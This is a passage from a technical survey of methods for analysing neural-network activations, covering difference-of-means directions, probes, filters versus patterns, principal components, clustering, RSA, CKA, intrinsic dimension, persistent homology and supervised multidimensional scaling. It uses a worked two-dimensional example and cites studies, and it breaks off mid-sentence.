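In CausalGym, the difference of means had nearly as large an effect as a linear probe, although it requires no training. Both methods use the same labels, but they can find very different directions, which suit different tasks.

### Prototypes, differences and pairs

A class prototype is the mean activation of all inputs that share a value of the concept. With n₊ inputs that have the concept and n₋ that don't, the prototypes and their difference are

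μ₊ = (1/n₊) Σ hᵢ, summed over inputs with the concept

μ₋ = (1/n₋) Σ hᵢ, summed over inputs without it

Δ = μ₊ − μ₋

A related method takes principal components of paired differences. It computes δᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ for each of n pairs of inputs that differ in the concept, then finds the unit vector v that maximises Σᵢ (v·δᵢ)². Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues note in *Aggregate and conquer* (2025) that this method needs pairs of positive and negative examples. Prototypes and their difference can be computed from labelled inputs that are not paired.

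When the inputs do come in pairs, the mean of the differences is the difference of the means:

(1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) = (1/n) Σ hᵢ⁺ − (1/n) Σ hᵢ⁻ = μ₊ − μ₋

In the running example, the activations (3, 2) and (1, 2) are a matched pair with formality 2, and (0, −1) and (−2, −1) are a matched pair with formality −1. Both differences are (2, 0). The prototypes are (1.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which also differ by (2, 0). The formula is therefore the same with or without pairing, but pairing cancels the nuisance, formality, exactly. With 100 unpaired sentences per tense, the two groups' average formality would typically differ by chance by about 0.28, and Δ would be off by that much along (1, 1).

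A prototype can also be useful on its own. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, recorded activations while a language model reasoned step by step. They patched each one into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately, and labelled it "recovering" if the answer was then correct and "failed" if not. For each question they averaged the two groups, then rotated the immediate run's last activation to point along a chosen combination of the averages. These are the mean accuracies for LLaMA 3.1 8B over 25 tasks:

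| Vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (immediate answer) | 46% |
| Recovering prototype | 80% |
| Recovering prototype minus half the failed one | 85% |
| Failed prototype | 9% |

The labels depend on the correct answer, so these results show that a helpful direction exists for most questions, but not how to find it for a new question. Averaging the directions over a whole task brought accuracy back to 46%.

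The analyst also has to decide what "without the concept" means. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes a bipolar difference, such as positive minus negative sentiment, from a unipolar one, such as positive sentiment minus none. An analyst can easily build one while intending the other. Human raters found that for three of Henry's 17 concepts, many of the "concept-absent" examples were opposites. For moral valence, they were morally bad rather than neutral. Henry notes that a probe separates opposites perfectly, so high accuracy doesn't rule out this mistake.

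### Filters and patterns

In the running example, which comes from brain imaging, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe two sensors in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One records a brain signal plus a distractor such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the distractor. The best classifier, like the ideal probe, gives both sensors equally large weights. A surgeon who assumed that large weights show where the brain signal is could therefore operate in the wrong place.

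Haufe and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of model. A backward model estimates the concept from the data, and its weights are a filter. A forward model describes the data as a product of the concept, and its weights are a pattern. For a single concept c and activations with covariance matrix Σ, the best linear versions are

pattern: a = Cov(h, c) / Var(c)

filter: w = Σ⁻¹ Cov(h, c)

In the running example, c has variance 1 and is independent of d, so Cov(h, c) = (1, 0). The first coordinate, c + d, has variance 5. The second, d, has variance 4, and the covariance between them is 4:

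Σ = [5 4; 4 4]

Σ⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 1.25]

The pattern is (1, 0), the direction in which activations move when the tense changes. Multiplying it by Σ⁻¹ gives the filter, (1, −1), which is the ideal probe. Multiplying the filter by Σ gives (1, 0) again, so an analyst with a linear probe and the covariance of the activations can compute the pattern without the labels.

The difference of means is a pattern. The average activation is (1, 0) for past tense and (−1, 0) for present tense, so Δ = (2, 0), which is the true direction of c. But projecting an activation onto Δ gives a multiple of c + d, which has the wrong sign whenever the formality d is opposite in sign to the tense c and larger in magnitude. For a past-tense sentence, the sign is correct if d > −1, which happens about 69% of the time because d has a standard deviation of 2.

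The probe reads perfectly but is a worse vector to add. Its direction is (1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − 1(1, 1), so adding it increases the property along (1, 0) by 2 but also decreases the property along (1, 1) by 1.

| Direction | Inputs classified correctly | Effect of adding it to an activation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (2, 0) | about 69% | raises c by 2, leaves d unchanged |
| Ideal probe, (1, −1) | 100% | raises c by 2, lowers d by 1 |

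So if the concept was independent of the nuisance in the examples, a filter is better for detecting the concept and a pattern is better for steering.

The two directions also differ in real networks. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained linear probes to tell recovering activations from failed ones. The probes' weights did not point along the difference between the two groups' averages, so they built their directions from the averages instead.

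In other cases the difference of means and a trained probe give nearly the same result. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a cosine similarity of 0.991 between the sentiment directions that the difference of means and a logistic regression probe gave in GPT-2 small's first layer. In a larger network, Pythia-1.4b, swapping activations along the difference of means moved the output 73.9% of the way to the opposite sentiment on template reviews, compared with 71.1% for the probe. On real reviews, the difference of means moved it 27.5% of the way and the probe 30.8%. The choice between the two methods matters most when activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

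### The hidden model

One natural way to classify with prototypes is to assign each activation to the nearest one. Expanding the squared distances gives

‖h − μ₋‖² − ‖h − μ₊‖² = 2Δ·h − (‖μ₊‖² − ‖μ₋‖²)

so this rule is a linear classifier with weights Δ. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) shows when those weights are the best possible. If both groups are Gaussian, equally common and have the same covariance matrix W, the optimal classifier uses the weights W⁻¹Δ. These point along Δ if W is isotropic, meaning that the activations within each group vary equally in every direction with no correlations. As von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, put it, the difference of means is a special case of LDA. The running example is as far from isotropic as possible because all the variation within a group lies along (1, 1).

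The difference of means also solves a regression problem. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) finds concept vectors for image networks by predicting the activations from the label, the reverse of what a probe does. It shows that when the label is binary, the solution is the difference of means.

The difference of means is therefore model-free only to a degree. Computing it requires no assumptions about the distribution of activations. But it works best as a detector under the isotropic Gaussian model, and using it as a steering vector assumes that the concept shifts every activation by roughly the same vector.

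Henry's results show how much the detection assumption reduces detection performance. In the August 2026 revision of *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry fitted three methods to the same 400 activations and tested them on 100 others, for 17 concepts in each of six language models. Across these 102 combinations of concept and model, the mean AUROC was 0.998 for logistic regression, 0.997 for LDA and 0.965 for the difference of means. Most of the difference came from a minority of combinations. Logistic regression's AUROC was only 0.002 higher in the 54 combinations where the difference of means reached 0.99, but 0.119 higher in the 22 where it fell below 0.95. Those 22 were mostly for deception, threat severity, causation and authorization.

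Henry's LDA detected concepts almost perfectly with 400 examples, the same number as in CausalGym, so too few examples is a doubtful explanation for LDA's poor results there. A better explanation may be that LDA finds a filter, and filters can be poor directions to intervene on.

### From filter to pattern by degrees

Regularisation moves a probe's weights towards the pattern. With penalty λ, the ridge regression weights are (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Cov(h, c), where I is the identity matrix. In the running example, they turn away from (1, −1) as λ grows, and at λ = 100 they point along (104, −4), which is nearly the pattern's direction.

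Continuum regression, which Stone and Brooks introduced in 1990, makes a similar trade-off explicit. It looks for the vector v of length 1 that maximises

J(v) = R²(v) · V(v)^γ

Here R² is the squared correlation between the reading v·h and the concept, V is the variance of that reading, and γ ≥ 0 sets how much variance counts. At γ = 0 only the correlation matters, and the answer is the filter. At γ = 1 the product is proportional to (v·Δ)², so the answer is the difference of means. As γ grows, the answer approaches the first principal component, which in the running example is about (0.75, 0.66), close to the nuisance direction.

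Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this whole family in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, using Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In their November 2026 experiment, all 2,066 training images showed waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so a classifier could label them correctly from the background alone. They froze an image network, DINOv2, and trained a classifier on its activations, with a penalty on how much the classifier's output depended on a given background direction. They repeated this with directions for values of γ from 0 to 3, which they estimated from validation images showing each type of bird on both backgrounds. They scored each classifier by its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background.

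The direction of the penalty matters. In the running example, let c be the background and d the bird. A linear classifier ignores c only if its weights are at right angles to the pattern (1, 0). A penalty along the filter (1, −1) would allow the weights (1, 1), which give the output c + 2d and so still depend on the background.

At γ = 0, worst-group accuracy was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a non-linear one, both lower than with an ordinary logistic probe. Accuracy then rose quickly, levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and fell as the direction turned towards the principal component. The non-linear classifier did best near γ = 1.5, where its accuracy was about 1.5 points higher than with the difference of means. Several directions therefore work about equally well, and Fel and colleagues prefer the difference of means because it is the only one with a simple formula. The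 result covers one data set and a task that calls for a pattern, so it doesn't show that probes are poor detectors.

### Means or principal components of differences

For matched pairs, the difference of means Δ is the average of the within-pair differences δᵢ. The first principal component of the uncentered δᵢ is the leading eigenvector of their second moment, Cov(δ) + ΔΔᵀ. If Δ is large compared with the variation between pairs, the two directions are nearly the same.

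The average of the differences and their first principal component can point in different directions when the pairs are badly matched. Suppose someone pairs past-tense and present-tense sentences in the running example without matching their formality. The differences are then (2, 0) plus a random multiple of (1, 1) with variance 8. Their average is still (2, 0), but their first principal component is (0.79, 0.62), which is 38 degrees from the concept.

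Henry compared the two methods on the same 102 cells, with the same training and test examples. Henry applied each method at two layers: the one where the groups were furthest apart, and a later "handoff" layer just after that stretch of the network. Henry also repeated the fits with 10 to 200 training pairs. The difference of means had an AUROC 0.0071 higher at the handoff layer (95% confidence interval 0.0033 to 0.0111) and 0.0045 higher at the other layer. Its average AUROC was higher in all six models, but the methods are practically equivalent by Henry's pre-registered criterion.

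As the algebra predicts, the gap was widest where the two directions differed most. Henry reports an average gap of 0.003 where their cosine was at least 0.99 and 0.139 where it was below 0.90. These averages would imply an overall gap of about 0.028, which doesn't match the headline figures, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact sizes. Henry also used matched pairs and looked for single directions, which favoured the difference of means.

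Some researchers subtract the average difference before taking the principal component. Unless the order within each pair is random, this removes Δ itself and leaves only how the differences vary from pair to pair, which would be nothing in the running example's matched pairs.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared the difference of means with this centred version on four language models. The task was to pick a correct program from four candidates. The difference of means did better on both benchmarks, and its best set-up reached 71% to 77% accuracy on the larger one. When they fitted the same set-up to synthetic programming tasks instead, accuracy on that benchmark fell to between 16% and 28%, around the level of guessing. Using pairs of programs that differed only in a planted bug did not improve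 the direction either, so careful matching doesn't guarantee that a direction will transfer.

### When the difference of means fails

Confounded examples are the most serious problem. If past-tense sentences are more formal on average, the difference of means in the running example becomes

Δ = (2, 0) + (average d for past − average d for present) · (1, 1)

If the average formality is 1 for past-tense sentences and −1 for present-tense sentences, then Δ = (4, 2), and steering with Δ changes tense and formality equally. More data of the same kind doesn't fix this, even if some sentences break the correlation between tense and formality. Those sentences would be enough for an unregularised linear probe to separate the two. Averaging within each level of formality first, then giving every level the same weight in both groups, can correct the difference of means.

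Unequal group sizes are less harmful because each group is averaged separately, so the imbalance only makes the smaller group's average noisier. Von Rütte and colleagues write the direction as Σ yᵢhᵢ, with labels yᵢ of +1 and −1, but this shortcut works only for balanced data like theirs. With unequal groups, the sum also includes a multiple of the overall average activation.

Wrong labels can reverse the direction. Henry found that about 72% of the pairs for one concept, exfiltration, had reversed labels. If correct labels would give a difference of means Δ, and the mislabelled pairs resemble the rest, these labels give (1 − 2 × 0.72)Δ = −0.44Δ. The uncentred principal component would keep its axis, because swapping the members of a pair only changes the sign of their difference δᵢ, which leaves (v·δᵢ)² unchanged. The analyst would still need correct labels to know which end of the axis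 means "present".

A single outlier can have a similar effect. Suppose one of 100 past-tense activations has a second coordinate 300 higher than it should be. The prototype then moves by 3 in that coordinate, and Δ changes from (2, 0) to (2, 3). Using medians or trimmed means reduces the problem, as does scaling every activation to length 1. Von Rütte and colleagues scale their activations this way because it slightly improved accuracy.

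Even good examples can be too few to give a stable direction. Henry split the set of example pairs in half and computed a direction from each half. The mean cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.966 to 0.975 for seven language models, but 0.760 for Gemma-2-2b. A probe could still detect the concepts in Gemma's activations, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.999. Henry estimates that Gemma-2-2b would need about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for an equally stable direction. The split-half check takes very little compute, so it is worth doing before using any difference of means.

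A categorical concept with more than two values needs more than one vector. K categories have K prototypes, whose differences can span up to K − 1 dimensions. Subtracting the mean for all other languages from the mean for French gives a direction that depends on which other languages are in the data. For a numerical concept such as the year, the pattern formula Cov(h, c) / Var(c) still applies and gives the average change in activation per year.

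That average can mislead if the concept follows a curve. For example, a network might place the months evenly around a circle, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). January minus July is (2, 0), and projecting onto it gives April and October the same value. Steering from July towards January along this vector passes through (0, 0), which doesn't represent any month. Fel and colleagues point out that a linear method may be able to read a curved concept even when changing it requires a non-linear intervention. On the circle, two directions together identify every month, but moving from one month to the next requires following the curve.

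## Distances, clusters and shape: neither labels nor a model of concepts

An analyst without labels can still use the activations to compute the directions along which they vary most, which inputs lie close together and what shape the activations form. These methods don't need an equation linking activations to concepts, but they also give the analyst no way to target a particular concept.

| Tool | Takes in | Returns |
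|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Activations | Directions, in order of variance |
| k-means clustering | Activations and a number of groups, k | A group for each input, and k group averages |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | Two tables of pairwise similarities for the same inputs | A correlation |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | Two tables of activations for the same inputs | A score from 0 to 1 |
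| Intrinsic-dimension estimate | Distances from each input to its nearest neighbours | A number of dimensions |
| Neighbour graph | Pairwise distances and a number of neighbours | Path lengths between inputs |
| Persistent homology | Pairwise distances | Pieces and loops, with the range of distances over which each exists |

### Principal components and clusters

Let X be the table of activations after subtracting the average activation from every row. The covariance matrix is then Σ = XᵀX/n, and the first principal component is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

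vᵀΣv

This is the variance of the reading v·h. The solution satisfies Σv = λv, where λ is the variance along v. Each later component maximises the same variance while staying at right angles to the earlier components.

In the running example, Σ = [5 4; 4 4]. The first component, about (0.75, 0.66), holds 95% of the variance. It lies 3.6 degrees from the nuisance direction (1, 1), and its reading is 0.75c + 1.41d, so its sign gives the correct tense for only about 60% of inputs. The second component, (0.66, −0.75), holds the other 5%. Its reading is 0.66c − 0.09d, which gives the correct tense for more than 99.9% of inputs. An analyst who keeps only the first component therefore discards nearly all the information about tense.

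k-means clustering looks for k centres that minimise the total squared distance from each activation to its nearest centre. It alternates between assigning activations to centres and moving each centre to the average of its group. With k = 2 and plenty of data, it cuts the running example across its longest direction. The line between the two centres again points along (0.75, 0.66), so the clusters are roughly formal and informal sentences, and they match the tense about 60% of the time.

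Both methods work better if the concept accounts for most of the variance, and analysts can sometimes arrange this through their choice of inputs. If the formality d had a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 2, the first component would be (1.00, 0.04) and would classify tense almost perfectly. Tigges and colleagues' study of sentiment shows the same thing in a real network, GPT-2 small. The researchers gave the algorithms no labels, but they chose sentiment as the property to vary by using film reviews written to a template in which little else changed. In the network's first layer, the first principal component had a cosine similarity of 0.946 with the difference of means, and the line between two k-means centres had one of 0.831. On extreme-scoring tokens from ordinary web text, the two unlabelled directions identified sentiment correctly 81% and 78% of the time, against 80% for the difference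 of means.

Variance can also be a poor guide to what a network computes. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify inputs by two features, one linear and easy, the other highly non-linear. It classified new inputs perfectly by both, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The top principal components showed clear groups only for the easy feature. Part of the reason is that the network learned the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap.

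Clustering also requires that inputs with the concept form a separate group. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, using labels to find a linear separator for each concept. On one set of images, even in the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens without it. If a direction chosen with labels leaves most tokens mixed together, clustering without labels is unlikely to separate them.

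Groups of inputs become hard to separate when a network represents many concepts at once, probably because sharing one concept only slightly reduces the distance between two inputs. Suppose each input contains 20 concepts at strength 1, with directions at right angles. Two inputs with no concept in common are √40 ≈ 6.32 apart, and two that share one concept are √38 ≈ 6.16 apart. Superposition makes separation harder because the directions overlap. If they overlap as much as random directions do in 400 dimensions, interference typically changes the dot product of two inputs by about 1, as much as sharing a concept does.

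### Similarity matrices

A similarity matrix records how alike each pair of inputs is. RSA, which comes from neuroscience, correlates the entries of two such matrices. The second matrix can come from another network, from a brain, or from a hypothesis about how the inputs should be arranged.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, used RSA to study how language models arrange the days of the week. They averaged each day's activations over many prompts to get a centre cᵢ, subtracted the mean c̄ of all the centres, and computed

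Dᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(cᵢ − c̄, cⱼ − c̄)

If N items lie in order around a ring, the expected distances are

Tᵢⱼ = min(|i − j|, N − |i − j|)

The RSA score is the rank correlation between D and T over all pairs. Computing D requires no template, but the template T specifies where each day belongs, so comparing D with T uses labels. RSA can also compare two networks with each other, which requires no labels.

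The running example shows how a nuisance can determine the score. The four activations are (3, 2), (1, 2), (0, −1) and (−2, −1), and each one's nearest neighbour has the same formality and the opposite tense. The template sets the distance to 0 for pairs that share a value and 1 for other pairs. The rank correlation is then 0.85 for formality and −0.43 for tense, although the activations encode both exactly.

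David and Fomin's results also show that whether the usual ring of weekdays appears depends on the prompts. With no special instruction, the usual weekday order scored about 0.6 to 0.8. When they told Gemma 4 31B that the only valid order was a scrambled one, the scrambled order scored 0.87 on average and the usual order −0.03. Some smaller models kept the usual ring despite the instruction.

The choice of distance measure also matters, because a few large coordinates can dominate the result. Suppose two activations share a coordinate of 1,000, and their remaining coordinates form vectors of length 100 at right angles to each other. The activations have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though the similarity is 0 without the shared coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called such coordinates rogue dimensions and standardised every coordinate to correct for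 them. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) removed oversized dimensions from 19 text encoders and found that these dimensions caused the gap between cosine and rank-based measures.

Subtracting the average activation removes a large coordinate if it is constant, and David and Fomin found this step essential. Standardising also deals with large coordinates that vary, but it can do harm. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* cites 2021 work in which removing outlier dimensions from the language model BERT damaged the model. The corrected distance may be more useful to the analyst but further from what the network uses.

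### Scores for whole networks

CKA compares two networks, or two layers, in a single number. A 2025 survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, calls it one of the most widely used measures of its kind. Let X and Y hold the two sets of activations for the same inputs, with the average subtracted from each column. Linear CKA, from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, is

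CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The same number is the cosine similarity between the two similarity matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, if one reads each matrix as a long vector.

Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by a constant leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because they proved that a score unaffected by any invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish between networks that have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs and whose activations span that many dimensions. The drawback is that CKA depends mostly on the directions with the largest variance.

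Suppose a second network represents only formality and a third represents only tense. The running example contains all the information in both, but with plenty of data its CKA is 0.94 with the formality network and 0.12 with the tense network. Duplicating the coordinate d in the running example's activations adds no information, yet it lowers the CKA with the tense network to 0.08. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists duplication and unequal scaling among the irrelevant factors that affect both RSA and CKA. It also cites a comparison across a collection of models in which RSA and CKA scores correlated at only 0.64.

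Lampinen and colleagues found the same problem with RSA in trained networks. A network trained on both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard feature did not even look particularly similar to one another. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, suggests this is partly because there are many ways to represent a non-linear feature such as whether a sum is odd.

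High CKA scores can hide differences in how networks process information. In *ORION*, Gokul and Meher (2026) trained small transformers on puzzles that require tracking a changing state, some with extra supervision of that state. CKA between the networks was 0.94 to 0.99 at every layer. But the final-layer activations moved 1.18 times the typical spread between puzzle steps in the baseline, and only 0.44 times in the version with extra supervision and a different encoding of position.

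Low scores are ambiguous as well. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, considered two networks that represent the same n features in m dimensions, with m smaller than n. Write each activation as h = Az, where z holds the feature strengths. The dot product of two activations is then

hᵢ·hⱼ = zᵢᵀ(AᵀA)zⱼ

so it depends on how A packs the features together as well as on the features themselves. If the features are uncorrelated and the two networks pack them independently at random, both RSA and CKA come out at roughly m/n when m is much smaller than n. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, that is about 0.1 for identical features. In simulations, two networks with only some features in common could score higher than two with all of them in common, if the second pair compressed them more.

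Networks with similar training may pack their features in similar ways, and the scores would then fall less. Liu and colleagues found some evidence of the effect in pairs of image networks, where sparse codes computed from one network usually predicted the other's activations better than the raw activations did. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both networks. This might help, since linear compression tends to preserve neighbourhoods better than long distances.

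### Counting dimensions

The intrinsic dimension of a set of activations is the number of coordinates it takes to locate a point within the set, such as 1 for a curve and 2 for a surface. Common estimators work from distances to nearest neighbours. Let Tᵢ be the distance from an activation to its i-th nearest neighbour. With k neighbours, the estimate at that activation is

dimension ≈ 1 / [average of log(Tₖ/Tᵢ) for i = 1, …, k − 1]

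In a set of dimension D, the number of neighbours within distance r grows as r to the power D, so when D is large, the second-nearest neighbour is only slightly further away than the nearest. D can be estimated as the inverse of the average of log(T₂/T₁) over all inputs, where T₁ and T₂ are the distances from an input to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. For example, an average of 0.05 gives an estimate of 20.

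These estimates are far smaller than the width of the network. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak of about 19 to 22 in six models with widths of 768 to 2,048. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) finds that the estimate peaks in the middle layers of every model it examines. Researchers have often interpreted such rises and falls as stages of processing.

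Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, proved that this reading is wrong if it concerns the true dimension. Most layers are Lipschitz, meaning they can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, and a Lipschitz function can't increase the dimension of its input. The true dimension therefore can't rise across these layers, although the estimates do. They also found that the estimators underestimate the true dimension by more as that dimension grows, so estimates of around 20 for different models are weak evidence that their true dimensions are equal.

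The estimates may still measure something useful. A ribbon 1 unit long and a hundred-thousandth of a unit wide has two dimensions, but 1,000 points on it look like a line. If a layer widens the ribbon, the estimate rises from about 1 to about 2 because the existing variation across its width becomes visible at the scale of the sample.

Neither the true intrinsic dimension nor its estimate is a count of concepts. The running example's activations lie on two parallel lines, one for each tense, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. Formality varies along the lines, while tense only determines which line an activation is on and so does not add a dimension.

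### Pieces and loops

Persistent homology can find those two lines. The usual construction, Vietoris–Rips, connects every pair of points within a distance ε and fills in any triangle whose three corners are all connected. As ε grows from zero, separate pieces merge, and loops appear and later fill in. *HOLE* (2025) gives the standard interpretation that features lasting over a wide range of ε are real structure and brief ones are noise.

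The running example has thousands of sentences, so neighbouring points on each line connect at a very small ε. Apart from a few isolated points at the ends, the data then form two pieces, one per tense, until ε reaches 1.41 and the lines join. Persistent homology finds a concept that k-means misses, but only because the space between the lines is empty, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate would fill it.

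If the twelve months are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, they stay separate points until ε = 0.52, when each connects to the next and a loop appears. The loop lasts until ε = 1.73, when triangles fill the middle. David and Fomin found a dominant loop of this kind when they told a model that the seven days of the week formed a cycle, but none when they described the same days as a tree.

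The meaning of the result depends on what the points are. In *TIPS* (2026), they are the tokens of a single question. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), they are the final tokens of 250 prompts, and 41 numbers summarize the pieces and loops at each stage of training. A loop alone doesn't show what it represents, since months, compass directions and hours of the day could all produce one.

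### Distances along a curve

Pieces and loops say nothing about how far apart two values of a concept are. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, link distances between activations to distances within a concept. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between them, such as years separated by |x − y|, and make two assumptions. Each value corresponds to one point on a continuous curve or surface of unit vectors, and for nearby values the cosine similarity depends only on their distance δ:

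cos = g(δ²), where g decreases at 0

For unit vectors, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 − 2cos. When δ is small, this is approximately −2g′(0)δ², so a small step δ in the concept moves the activation by √(−2g′(0)) · δ. Adding up small steps gives their theorem:

length of path in activations = √(−2g′(0)) × length of path in the concept

Straight-line distances can be misleading if the curve bends, but distances along it should be proportional to distances within the concept.

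To test this, Modell and colleagues connected each activation to its K nearest neighbours, with K as small as possible without splitting the graph, and measured the shortest path between every pair. For twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small, the order along the curve was almost perfect, with a rank correlation above 0.99. The path lengths fitted differences in log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, much better than they fitted the number of years between two dates. The correlation on the log scale was 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. For days of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, path lengths had a correlation of 0.97 with distances around a circle. The evidence for colours was weaker.

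These fits are impressive, but Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one had failed. They also built the graphs from processed data, having isolated the years with a sparse autoencoder and reduced the text embeddings to a few principal components. The graph is fragile because a single noisy point between 1910 and 1990 can create a short cut that makes most of the path lengths wrong, and analysts often have to remove such links by hand. Testing a distance also requires knowing the year of each activation, which brings the method close to fitting labelled curves. For concepts such as emotions, even guessing the right distance is hard.

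### Factorising a similarity matrix

A similarity matrix may show that a network treats a dog as more like a cow than a car without showing why. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, split the matrix S into a few dimensions:

S ≈ WWᵀ, with every entry of W at least 0

Each row of W gives one input's weights. If a dog has weights (2, 1), a cow (2, 0) and a car (0, 1), the dog's similarity is 4 to the cow and 1 to the car. Someone might name the first dimension "animal" and the second "common in towns". Mahner and colleagues hide some of the similarities and choose the number of dimensions that best predicts them.

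They applied the method to CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, using 1,854 pictures of objects. Some of the resulting dimensions matched colours and others matched meanings such as being animate. In simulations with known dimensions, the factorisation detected them through more noise than RSA did. Its advantage was greatest for dimensions that contributed little to the overall similarity, which whole-space scores tend to miss.

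This method is on the model-based side of the grid. Computing S is model-free, but approximating it as WWᵀ explicitly assumes that similarities are sums of non-negative contributions, and an algorithm adjusts W to minimise the squared error. Principal components also give a low-rank approximation of a similarity matrix, but they have an exact solution that doesn't depend on how many the analyst keeps. The factorisation can reach different solutions from different starting points, so Mahner and colleagues ran it 30 times and kept the most typical result. They fit a model of similarities rather than activations, and W gives weights for the inputs but no direction to add to an activation.

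A factorisation with too many dimensions fits noise. Mahner and colleagues warn that the extra dimensions may still look meaningful, so being able to name a dimension does not show that it is real.

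## Fitting curves and surfaces to labelled concepts

Modell and colleagues had to know the year behind each activation to compare distances along a curve with distances between years. An analyst can also use such labels to fit the curve itself. Researchers call this work geometric, but they also use the word for methods that study shape without labels, such as persistent homology. The term describes what the analyst is looking for, not whether the method needs labels or fits a model. The two main methods for labelled shapes, supervised multidimensional scaling and the Manifold Probe, need labels and fit a model, so they belong in the same cell of the grid as trained probes.

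### Representation manifolds

A representation manifold is the curve or surface that activations trace as a continuous concept varies. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) defines it with a continuous map φ that gives each value z of the concept its own point φ(z) in activation space. A concept that runs along an interval, such as the year, gives a curve. The time of year gives a loop because it wraps around, and places on a map give a sheet because they have two coordinates. The shape can bend through more dimensions than the concept has. For example, a circle of months spans two dimensions, although the time of year is a single variable.

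The best-known examples are weekdays and months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave language models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and looked at the activations for the starting day. At many layers, the days formed a circle in the top two principal components, as did the months. GPT-2 had these circles too, although its accuracy on the questions was very low.

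Less familiar concepts can also form curves. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave the small language model Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number came close to the true distribution. Its activations formed one curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700, and another as the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200.

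The simplest way to fit such a curve is to average the activations for each value and draw a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces, through the averages. Sarfati and colleagues also trained one linear probe for each of nine means. Together the probes identified the mean with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. Probes for neighbouring means had similar weights, so the weights for a mean of 350 could be estimated from those for 300 and 400. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 was less accurate on pairs further along the curve, as one would expect if the concept's direction changes.

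### Supervised multidimensional scaling

A spline through the averages always produces a curve, so it can't show whether a circle describes the activations better than a line. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) designed a method for comparing such hypotheses about shape.

The analyst first chooses a distance between labels that expresses the hypothesised shape. For dates, let y run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. The circular hypothesis is then

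d(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|

This is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. On that circle, 1 January is about 0.5 from 1 December and 2 from early July. Under the linear hypothesis, where d = |yᵢ − yⱼ|, January and December would be at opposite ends of a line.

The next step is to find a linear projection W, usually to three dimensions, in which distances between activations match the chosen distances. The loss is

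L = Σ (‖W(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)², summed over all pairs

Minimising this directly takes a lot of computation, so Tiblias and colleagues instead compute a position for each label, such that the positions are the right distances apart, and use ridge regression to predict the positions from the activations. For the circular hypothesis, the positions are (cos 2πy, sin 2πy), so this means fitting two linear probes, one for each coordinate.

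Finally, the analyst computes the stress on held-out activations:

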